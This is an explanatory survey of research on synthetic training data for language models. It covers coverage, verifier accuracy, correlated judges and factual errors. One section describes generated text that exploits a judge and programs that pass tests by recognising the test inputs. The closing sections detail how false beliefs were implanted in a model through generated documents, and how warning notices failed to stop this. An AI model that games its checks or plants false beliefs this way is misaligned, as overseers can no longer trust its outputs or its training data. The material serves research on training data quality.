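*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" for the probability a model gives to good responses. It proves that methods such as drawing many drafts and keeping the best need coverage, and notes that a model's average loss can be a poor guide to it. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 of a generator's drafts for a hard question is good. With 1,000 drafts, there is about a 90% chance that none is good, so even a perfect verifier will usually leave that question out of the training set. Rejecting bad drafts makes a corpus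 more accurate, but it can also add gaps by removing hard questions.

Developers can look for gaps in a corpus by listing what it should contain. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula, which does this with taxonomies. For a collection of stories about cats, a model might first choose three features that vary: the type of cat, the form of the story and the intended audience. It then divides each into smaller and smaller categories, such as domestic cats, then shorthairs, then British shorthairs. The generator writes stories for combinations of these categories. A model then assigns each story to a category, and the team calculates the share of categories at each level that have at least one story.

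A corpus can cover broad categories well and finer ones badly. If it includes all four main types of cat but only 20 of 80 breeds, its coverage is 100% at the upper level and 25% at the lower one. Davidson and colleagues found that the variety of fine categories also mattered in training. On a test of computer security knowledge, student models trained on examples that varied only within the broad categories stopped improving sooner than those whose examples also drew on the finer ones.

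The taxonomy itself can have gaps. When the team compared generated taxonomies with six made by experts, they covered about three quarters of the experts' categories, while a plain prompt covered only about half. A category that the model doesn't know about will be missing from both the taxonomy and the text, so the count won't detect the gap. The count also treats a category with one story the same as one with a thousand, so it can't show whether the density ratio is high.

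By this measure, real datasets nearly always covered less than Simula's generated ones. The real datasets may have large gaps, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, or the taxonomies may include many categories that rarely come up in practice.

### The generator's knowledge as a ceiling

A generator's competence in a topic limits how well its text can cover that topic. Davidson and colleagues trained a small student model, Gemma 3 4B, on up to 512,000 examples per task from a larger generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was to name the category of weakness behind a software flaw from a description of the flaw. The student's accuracy rose from 40% to 65% at about 128,000 examples, then stopped improving. The generator's accuracy was 70%, so the student had closed about 83% of the initial gap.

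On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, the same generator scored 88%. The student's best score was 75%, and its score was still rising at the largest training set size. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap between student and generator affects how long adding data keeps helping.

This fits the idea that a generator's competence limits its student, but doesn't prove it. The student stopped five points short of the generator, so something else may have limited it, such as its size, the use of LoRA or repetition in the examples. The team writes elsewhere in the paper that the generator was unlikely to be the bottleneck, because the students remained well behind it.

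The ceiling applies most directly to students that copy whatever the generator writes. If a reliable verifier discards the wrong solutions, as in STaR, the student may do better than the generator's typical attempt.

A weak generator is most likely to do damage with hard examples. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions, the generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was only 57% accurate. Davidson and colleagues ranked the generated law questions by difficulty and trained separate students on the easiest 40%, the hardest 40% and a mixture. Only the students trained on the easy questions improved as the training set grew. The researchers suspect that the generator's answers to the hard questions were less accurate. On GSM8K, where the generator was much stronger, students trained on 64,000 hard examples were 10% more accurate than those trained on the same number of easy ones.

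When the generator reviewed its own examples, it rejected 61% of the law questions and between 2% and 9% of those for the other tasks. A developer could take such a high rate as a sign that the generator didn't know the subject well enough, although a confidently mistaken generator might approve its own errors. Keeping only the easy questions would reduce the errors but leave the hard part of the law uncovered.

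The generator's competence matters less when the facts come from a source, because rephrasing a page takes much less knowledge than answering a law examination. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rephrase the same web pages, then trained students on mixtures of rephrased and ordinary pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator was consistently better than text from the 3-billion-parameter one. Text from the 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than text from the 8-billion one, and was consistently worse when the pages were rephrased as clean, Wikipedia-style prose. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens of rephrased web text and saw no gain from generators with more than 1 billion parameters. The two teams disagree about the size at which larger generators stop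 helping, but both put it far below that of the largest generators.

### Can generated text replace real text?

If generated text covered the whole task with correct answers, a student model would need no other training data. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested this on two kinds of task, answering questions about a passage and deciding whether a passage supports a claim. For eight existing datasets, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate new examples from the passages. They then replaced more and more of the human examples with generated ones, keeping the training set the same size.

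Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones made little difference, but replacing the last 10% greatly reduced performance. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably gave better results than including none. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding more than 17,000 generated ones. On another, the equivalent number of generated examples was 200,000 according to a fitted curve, though Ashok and May advise against taking such numbers literally.

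Coverage may explain the result. The generated questions were longer than the human ones, and the generated text stayed closer to the wording of the passages, so a student trained only on it would have seen few questions in a person's own words. However, most of the human questions could be answered from the beginning of the passage, while the generated ones ranged more widely. The test questions came from the same human datasets, so the 125 examples may have taught the student how those datasets were written as well as how to do the task. The 90% figure also comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is far behind current generators, so it may not apply to them.

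Pretraining is different because the real task is to predict almost every kind of text. For the grid search in their October 2025 study, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters. They mixed web text with generated text in ten proportions, from no generated text to only generated text, and picked the proportion with the lowest loss on human text.

| Type of generated text | Best share in smaller runs | Best share in larger runs |
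|---|---|---|
| Web pages rephrased as clean prose | About 30% | About 30% |
| Web pages rephrased as questions and answers | About 50% | About 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Often under 5% | Higher, but generally below the shares for rephrased pages |

The difference between the types is consistent with a coverage problem. Text rephrased from a random sample of web pages keeps much of their range, while generated textbook chapters are all one kind of document. In longer runs with a model of 1 billion parameters, a mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds stayed behind web text alone.

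These shares also depend on the real text. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, which include a lot of poor writing that a generator could improve. Rephrased text might help less alongside a carefully selected web corpus. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens, far less than current frontier models. The study also measured average loss, which can hide failures on rare subjects.

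Later results mostly favour mixing generated text with real text, but differ on the best proportions. Niklaus and colleagues tried many prompts for rephrasing web pages, and training on the generated text alone was worse than mixing it with web text for every prompt. Kang and colleagues had found that larger models tolerated a high share of generated text less well. By contrast, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25% for one with 6 billion. The larger model was tested with only three amounts, of which 25% was the highest, so its best share could be higher.

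Whether generated text covers enough of the task can also depend on the measure used. In a smaller experiment in the same work, the model's predictions of ordinary text kept improving as more generated text was added, but most question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion generated tokens. A developer who chose the mixture only by prediction loss would have added too much generated text for question answering.

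When a model has already had most of its pretraining, the mix of real and generated text may matter little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on a further 10 billion tokens of real web text, generated questions and answers, or a mixture of the two. The average score on six tests rose from 0.373 to 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439 respectively. The questions were generated from the same documents as the real text, so the subjects covered were similar. The developers chose the real text because it did slightly better on general knowledge and mathematics.

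A weak generator can make a mixture worse than real text alone. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia articles and text from DistilGPT-2, a very small generator by current standards. With a fixed mixture of 30%, 60% or 90% generated text, the loss on real text was higher throughout than with real text alone. Models trained first on high-quality generated text and then on real text did better than models trained only on real text, and the benefit grew with the amount of generated text. When the generated text was low-quality, later training on real text didn't undo the harm.

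Generating more text from the same sources eventually stops helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes SynthLLM, a system that extracts concepts from many documents and combines them into new mathematics exercises. The gains became small at about 300 billion tokens. A student model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance with about 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion parameters needed about 4 trillion. Recombining concepts can greatly extend a corpus, but it can't supply a concept that none of the source documents contain.

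The developers of SYNTH, a corpus that expands Wikipedia articles into exercises, trained models entirely on generated text. *It's All Training* reports that a web-trained model with 600 million parameters gave no valid answers before post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. After post-training, it still trailed its SYNTH-trained counterpart by more than ten points. The comparison shows that a model can do well when trained only on generated text if the developers design that text around the skills they will test. The model's knowledge still depends on the chosen articles. One SYNTH model declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things those articles didn't cover, compared with 7% for a web-trained model.

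## How accurate must a check on generated text be?

When a generator gets many answers wrong, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on law exam questions, a developer can check the answers and train a student model only on those that pass, as STaR does. The student may then become the generator for another round.

Most verifiers reject some good drafts and accept some bad ones. The procedure can still work within limits that depend on the generator's error rate, the kind of knowledge involved, and whether the verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator.

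### Why choosing drafts can add information

An experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* shows the difference between writing a good answer and recognising one. Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a 5-by-5 matrix, five numbers that ordinary software can calculate. An answer counted as correct if its total error was below 1%.

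The model's first answer was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices. But the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, so the model could often generate a correct answer but not select it.

Generating more drafts can't give a student model more information about the right answer than the generator already contains, but an outside check on those drafts can. Accepting or rejecting a draft conveys at most one bit, and choosing one of 50 candidates conveys at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A conference poster for *Beyond Model Collapse* reports an experiment that generated answers for 12 million matrices and kept the roughly 20% that were within a 1% tolerance. A new model trained on those answers was correct 95% of the time at a looser tolerance of 2%, compared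 with 67% for the generator.

The benefit also depends on which model is trained on the accepted answers. In a smaller test with a million examples, a new model trained on the generator's accepted answers scored 72.1% at the 2% tolerance. Further training the generator itself on such answers lowered its score from about 66% to 61.8%. It had already solved those problems, so it probably had little to learn from them. Picking the best of 50 candidates, which included answers the generator would not have given first, raised its score to 74.1%.

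### The threshold for a useful check

Let p be the share of the generator's drafts that are wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct drafts and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Of all the drafts, the verifier therefore keeps

correct: (1 − p) × φ

wrong: p × ψ

Most of the kept drafts are correct when the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging (1 − p)φ > pψ gives

p < φ / (φ + ψ) = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

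Suppose 60% of the drafts are wrong and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts with a fairly strict verifier and a lenient one.

| | ψ = 0.3 | ψ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts kept | 360 | 360 |
| Wrong drafts kept | 180 | 420 |
| Share of kept drafts that are correct | 67% | 46% |
| Highest error rate the verifier can handle | 75% | 56% |

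The generator's error rate of 60% is below the first limit and above the second. Without a check, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%. A perfect verifier has ψ = 0, so its limit is 100%.

*Beyond Model Collapse* proves that the same expression, which it calls the breakdown point, determines whether a student succeeds in a simplified setting, where the student separates two classes with a single straight boundary and the amount of generated data is unlimited. Below the breakdown point, the student agrees with the best possible classifier on every example. Above it, the student learns the exact opposite, because most of the training labels are wrong and there are only two labels to choose from.

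Only the ratio of ψ to φ affects the threshold. A verifier that keeps 9% of correct drafts and 3% of wrong ones has the same threshold as one that keeps 90% and 30%. However, the first verifier requires ten times as many drafts to produce the same amount of training text, and it may also reduce coverage if it mostly rejects hard cases.

With limited data, the transition is less abrupt. In simulations, a student trained on examples kept by a weak verifier did best with about 10,000 of them and got worse with more. More data reduces random error, but the student also learns the verifier's mistakes more precisely.

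### Repeated rounds have a different threshold

A training set that is 46% correct fails the test above, but it is still better than the generator's output, which is 40% correct. One round of checking multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by φ/ψ. If the student reproduces the proportions in its training set and becomes the next generator, the share of correct drafts rises from 40% to 46%, then to 52%, and reaches 89% after ten rounds. These figures assume that φ and ψ stay the same. If they do, any verifier that accepts correct drafts more often than wrong ones will eventually produce a training set that passes the test.

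*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. It models the competing ways of solving a problem as populations under natural selection. When φ is greater than ψ, wrong solutions die out, and verifier errors mostly slow learning down. When φ is smaller, wrong solutions take over. When the two are equal, the scores favor neither correct nor wrong solutions. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the same boundary.

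*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how verifier errors affect training by deliberately corrupting unit test results while a model trained on programming problems. When 5% of correct programs failed and 5% of wrong ones passed, the model's highest average test score was 0.892. With both error rates at 30%, it was 0.869, and at 50% it was 0.781. A verifier with both rates at 50% is no better than a coin toss, so the 0.781 probably reflects what the model could already do and the reporting of the best point in each run. Most settings had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

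The errors in that experiment were random, so no particular kind of wrong program passed consistently. Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes on drafts of the same kind.

### Tests with imperfect verifiers

The eigenvalue experiment also tested random verifier errors, this time in filtered training data. The verifier kept every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. With no checking, a new model trained on 10 million generated answers did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy at the 1% tolerance nearly doubled.

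With 10 million examples, the student overtook the generator when the breakdown point reached about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping roughly 54% of the wrong answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* describes 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate. But the generator was only 20.2% accurate, so its error rate was about 80%, and the student improved with a weaker verifier than the formula requires. These figures imply that only about a third of the student's training answers were correct.

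The mismatch has two likely causes. The theory has two labels, whereas a wrong eigenvalue can be too high or too low by any amount. Many of the "wrong" answers were also nearly right, since two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2%. The experiment therefore supports using the breakdown point to rank verifiers, but not treating it as an exact limit for this task.

The team's second experiment used news summaries. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of choosing which generated summaries to keep:

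- *Human reference:* keep the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones.
- *Llama-3:* keep the summaries that a fine-tuned Llama-3 model found most probable.
- *Self-selection:* keep the summaries that the generator itself found most probable.

Selecting generated summaries by their word overlap with the human summaries worked best. When the team kept only the top eighth, the student even beat a model trained on all the human summaries. However, the test score was also based on word overlap with human summaries, so this method selected for what the test measured.

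The other two results were less expected. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but selecting with it worked no better than choosing at random. Self-selection produced a student that beat the generator. The measured breakdown points predicted this ranking.

The team explains that the breakdown point depends on how the generator and the verifier each relate to the truth and to one another, not on accuracy alone. Llama-2's summaries were less like Llama-3's own writing. The generator also tended to select easy examples that a student could learn from quickly, and the new articles provided information it hadn't trained on. A summary can be probable but false, so neither model was checking facts here.

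Accuracy can mislead even when a verifier gives direct verdicts, because it counts keeping a wrong draft and rejecting a correct one equally, though they affect the training set differently. Suppose again that 60% of drafts are wrong. A lenient verifier that keeps 95% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and 68% of what it keeps is correct. A cautious one that keeps 40% of correct drafts and 1% of wrong ones is right only 75% of the time, but 96% of what it keeps is correct. The cautious verifier is better if drafts are easy to produce and its rejections don't remove an important part of the task.

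### One shared rule or many separate facts

Whether a training set that is 67% correct is good enough depends on what the student has to learn. The theorem in *Beyond Model Collapse* is about learning a single boundary that applies to every example. Every correct label is evidence about that boundary, while random wrong labels shift the student's estimate of it in different directions, so with enough examples the errors largely cancel.

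This doesn't hold for the opening dates of bridges. Suppose a verified corpus gives the dates of 3,000 bridges, mentions each bridge once and is 67% correct. About 1,000 dates are false, and the 2,000 true ones don't help a student correct them. If the student memorises the corpus, it learns all of these errors, and an equally accurate corpus ten times as large would contain ten times as many.

Repetition can help if the errors are independent. If there are nine separate statements about each bridge, each with a two-thirds chance of being right, at least five are right about 86% of the time. But nine paraphrases of one mistaken belief all give the same wrong date. A check on separate facts therefore has to be accurate for each fact, because any particular fact can be wrong even when most statements in the corpus are correct.

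Even for shared rules, the errors have to be random rather than systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

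He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. With a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, so the model gave correct solutions no more probability than solutions that followed an equally regular false rule.

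The advantage over random errors was modest, and the smaller models in the main experiment didn't have it. A more common test compares the correct solution with only one wrong alternative. On that test, the same model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time, partly because its remaining probability was spread over many possible errors. The result for consistent rules had one exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the model favoured the correct version, with a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

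He cites earlier work in which neural networks memorised random labels, and other work in which they tolerated many of them. These findings are compatible because a network can learn a rule from the examples that follow it and still memorise some that don't. Developers therefore need to consider which kinds of error pass a check, as well as how many. A student model may still learn the method if 20% of the accepted solutions contain scattered arithmetic slips, but if that 20% all use the same wrong formula, which the verifier misses, the student may learn the formula too.

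### Repeated checking leads to the verifier's view

A verifier that consistently prefers the same wrong answer causes a further problem when a developer repeats the cycle. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with linear regression, where the model estimates a set of unknown numbers. The verifier has its own estimate of these numbers and accepts a generated example only if it is close enough to that estimate.

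The verifier's *bias* is the distance between its estimate and the truth. Its *selectivity* is how close an example must be to that estimate for the verifier to accept it. The verifier outputs only yes or no, not the estimate itself.

In the simplest case, each model estimates a single unknown number. Suppose the true value is 100, and individual measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. The first model averages 30 real measurements, so its estimate has a typical error of 1.8. It then generates new measurements around that estimate, and the verifier accepts those between 92 and 112. That range is centered on 102, so the verifier's bias is 2. The next model's estimate is the average of the accepted measurements.

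With n₀ real measurements, n₁ accepted ones and a standard deviation of σ, the average squared error after one round is approximately

σ² × ( m₂/n₁ + m₁² + m₂²/n₀ )

Here m₁ is the shift the filter causes, as a fraction of σ (0.14 in the example), and m₂ is the share of the variance that remains after filtering (0.29 in the example). Before the first round, the squared error is σ²/n₀.

The first term is random error in the generated sample, and it vanishes with enough data. The middle term is new. It comes from the verifier's bias, and more generated data doesn't reduce it. The last term is the error in the original estimate, which the filter has reduced by more than 90%. Filtering therefore improves the estimate when the random error it removes is greater than the error the verifier's bias adds.

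With unlimited generated data, the typical error in the example falls from 1.8 to 1.5 after one round, because the verifier rejects extreme values. It returns to about 1.8 after the second round and then rises towards 2.0. By then, the estimate is almost exactly 102, the middle of the verifier's range, and the 30 real measurements have almost no effect on it.

Yi and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, which they call its *knowledge center*, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The verifier's selectivity affects only how fast the model converges. In the example, each round removes about 71% of the distance to 102. A narrower range of 97 to 107 would remove about 92%, but the estimate would still end at 102.

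An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth, although this takes several rounds even with unlimited data. A strongly biased verifier can make the model worse from the first round. With a smaller bias, performance improves and then levels off or declines, so a developer who tests the model only after the first round might wrongly expect more rounds to improve it further.

A one-sided check is worse. The appendix proves that if the verifier rejects values on only one side, the estimate keeps drifting in the other direction without settling. For example, a judge that rejects biographies for too little detail but never for too much may push the text towards ever more detail, whether or not the generator has learned those details.

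Yi and colleagues also argue that the sharp threshold in the earlier theorem comes from treating the generator's errors as random noise in yes-or-no labels. In their model, the errors come from the generator's mistaken estimate, and performance changes smoothly with the verifier's bias, its selectivity and the amount of data. Both theories use linear models, so neither gives a reliable numerical limit for a language model.

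### Repeated checking of images and summaries

The team tested these predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images. Their verifier was a network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version was trained with all 60,000 real images. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier scored as most real, and retrained the generator on them.

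After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without checking, the images got much worse. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, improvement stopped early or reversed.

The strong verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so it could provide much information that the generator lacked. When the initial generator was trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented the decline but brought no improvement. This agrees with the data processing inequality, since the verifier had little information to add.

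A second measure tested how well the model accounted for real digits it had not seen. The model's score improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images (lower is better). The images kept getting sharper over the same period, so developers who looked only at individual images would have missed the decline. Yi and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the verifier rejecting the harder kinds of digit too often. The generator's 500 original images also limited its variety.

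For text, the team first trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles, and the verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering, they fluctuated around their starting point.

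The gain was small in absolute terms. The chart on the poster by Yi and colleagues runs from about 0.145 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gain was at most about 0.02. The experiment compared each draft with a human answer, which most developers don't have when they need generated text. It shows that repeated selection can work for a language model, but it doesn't test what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

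The poster also notes that the theory assumes a fixed verifier. In practice, a developer may replace the verifier with a newer model or train it together with the generator, and either could change the endpoint.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose a way for a model to check itself when real data is scarce. They claim that this prevents decline, which is a weaker requirement than learning something new.

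### Exact checkers and model judges

Exact verifiers apply a fixed procedure. A proof checker, for example, tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If the checker works correctly, ψ is zero on the question of whether the proof establishes the formal statement. But the checker doesn't test whether that statement faithfully translates the original problem, so a generator that turns a hard problem into an easy one can produce a valid proof that doesn't solve the original.

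Program tests are exact in a narrower sense, because they show only whether a program gives the expected output on the inputs tried. A sorting program that fails only on lists with duplicates will pass every test that has none. More tests can lower ψ, but if the expected outputs are wrong, as can happen when a model writes the tests, φ falls as well.

Checks on final answers in mathematics also make mistakes, usually by being too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of how the model wrote them. For example, a checker that compares strings might reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Model judges instead tend to give wrong solutions too much credit.

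The rule-based checker is usually the safer filter when the main concern is keeping out wrong answers, because rejecting correct drafts only wastes generation time, while accepting wrong ones trains the student model on errors. But it can reject some kinds of correct answers more often than others. If a checker accepts only short numerical answers, it will remove problems whose answers are formulas, and the student may get no training on that part of the subject. The same work describes a compromise in which a small language model reviews the checker's rejections. This can recover correct answers, but the model may also accept wrong ones.

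There may be no exact checker for a history, a summary or medical advice, so developers use model judges despite their errors. A judge's φ and ψ are averages, so it can still be unreliable on a particular subject. These averages also don't show whether its mistakes are random or the same as the generator's.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

Whether a judge shares the generator's mistakes can matter more than how accurate the judge is. Suppose a generator answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 30% of the time. A judge answers the same questions, and the developer keeps the cases where the two agree.

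If a generator is right 70% of the time and a judge is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, about 90% of the answers the judge keeps are correct. A judge that is right 90% of the time produces a worse training set if it errs only on questions that the generator also gets wrong. It then approves a third of the generator's errors, and 87.5% of the kept answers are correct.

Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options and random errors, this would happen a third of the time. The models agreed more often than chance, and the correlation was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors, but those it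 does make may be more like the generator's.

Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judged which of two responses was better, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. The 2025 study had found a clear difference between the two groups, but it used different tasks and measures, so the newer result doesn't refute it. The newer result does weaken the case for treating a judge as independent because it comes from a different company.

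Adding more judges has the same limitation. If five judges share a blind spot, a unanimous vote is little better than one opinion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used judges' votes to test whether one system was better than another. In up to 28% of comparisons, treating each vote as independent evidence gave a statistically significant winner, but allowing for correlated votes did not. The paper proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated.

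A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster specialised decision models on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even with more effort. A second decision model, from another vendor and built on a different underlying model, also had correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded examples.

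Some of these apparent errors may come from the human labels. The graders sometimes disagreed, and they may have followed unwritten conventions that any judge reading the criteria literally would miss. The study can't distinguish these causes from shared training. The effect on corpus filtering is similar whatever the cause, because judges that misread the criteria in the same way will approve the same unsuitable drafts.

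### Text that exploits the judge

Repeated selection can make a rare error common if the judge fails to catch it. Suppose that 40% of a generator's drafts are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of them. Another 1% of drafts contain a false claim with an impressive-looking reference, and the judge accepts all of these. The remaining 59% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 30% of them.

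By its average figures, the judge is accurate enough for this generator, which gets 60% of its drafts wrong. The judge keeps about 31% of all wrong drafts, so it can handle an error rate of up to 74%. If each student reproduces the proportions in its training set, the share of correct drafts rises from 40% to about 95% in five rounds, as the ordinary errors disappear.

The drafts with impressive references keep spreading because the judge accepts them slightly more often than correct ones. They become as common as correct drafts after about 35 rounds. After 60 rounds, only about 7% of the drafts are correct, although the judge accepts almost everything the generator writes.

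In this example, selection alone spreads whatever the judge overrates, even though no model tries to deceive the judge. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, and a generator that actively searches for high scores may find such a weakness sooner. A proof checker leaves fewer errors to exploit, but a program can pass incomplete tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

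To detect the problem, a developer has to re-estimate φ and ψ on drafts from the latest round, using answers from a source other than the judge. Measuring them only at the start isn't enough, because harmful drafts are then only 1% of the total. The judge's acceptance rate can't reveal the problem either, since it rises both when drafts improve and when they exploit the judge.

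## What do false statements in the training text do to the student?

Even a good check lets some false statements through, and many corpora get no factual check at all. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, which also forms a chapter of *Continually self-improving AI*, estimates how many documents contain errors in that case. Its generator learned from pairs of related web documents and then wrote new documents based on real ones, and the developers didn't filter out false claims. They had a model judge 10,000 documents from each of three sources:

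| Source | Factual error | No factual error | Not checkable | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 1.81% | 66.74% | 31.44% | 2.6% |
| Generated, from 10 billion tokens of real text | 15.09% | 50.47% | 34.43% | 23.0% |
| Generated, from 50 billion tokens of real text | 8.65% | 59.43% | 31.91% | 12.7% |

With samples this large, chance has little effect on the figures, but the judge's mistakes might affect them. Its prompt contained the document but no reference source, so it could check claims only against what it had learned in training. It also gave one verdict per document, so an article with a single wrong date counted the same as one that was wrong throughout. The table therefore doesn't show what share of claims is false.

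The judge may have missed the errors that generators are most likely to make. Its instructions classed documents about private or unknown subjects as "not checkable", along with opinion pieces. A page about the Marlow Street bridge would probably have been one of these, and generators often have to guess at facts that rare. The judge could also object to correct statements. One generated article said that a company in the Netherlands owned the glue brand UHU. The published list of errors includes "Netherlands" because UHU is based in Germany, but both statements can be true. The gap in error rates between real and generated text is therefore more reliable than any single rate, as long as the judge made similar mistakes on all three sources.

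Adding text with the 15% error rate to the real data still raised most question-answering scores, up to a point. But a test can cover only a tiny part of a corpus, so higher scores don't show that the student didn't learn the false claims.

### Implanting false facts on purpose

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately trained models on false text. For each of 24 false facts, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. A generator then planned, wrote and revised different kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per fact. The team mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time.

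The results depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up well |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up well |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up |
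| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny |

The first group was the easiest, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted those claims and many already seemed likely to it.

A model can repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else, so the team measured the *depth* of each belief. "Belief" here describes how the model behaves. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). The team asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the false fact, but a model that had absorbed it would answer them differently. Another model judged which temperature each answer fitted better, and the team left out ambiguous answers.

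They then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived all three challenges, and the trained models often defended them with details from the invented documents. When they instead stated the false fact in a system prompt, without training the model on it, the model used the fact in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged.

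Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, kept its implanted false beliefs even when it wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning first. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the false beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

Obvious errors were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The team also looked for a consistent difference between the internal representations of implanted falsehoods and true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found one for most of the facts, but they found no such difference for any event after the end of the training data or for three of the five events before it.

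Models usually began to accept a fact after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Documents that agreed with each other and stated the fact directly worked much better than vague or inconsistent ones. Whether the experts they cited were real or invented made no difference. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the fact in indirect tasks. Asking a generator to retell facts in many styles may therefore also make the student more likely to apply false ones in such tasks.

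### Recognising a fake document and learning from it anyway

Training on generated documents changed the beliefs of Llama 3.3 70B even though the original model rated the documents for most of the facts as highly synthetic. Slocum and colleagues, who collected these ratings before the training, found that they were often nearly as high as the ratings for documents that carried an explicit warning.

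Next, the team added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the obvious errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet models easily spotted the notice and recognised the content as false when the team asked them whether the documents were trustworthy.

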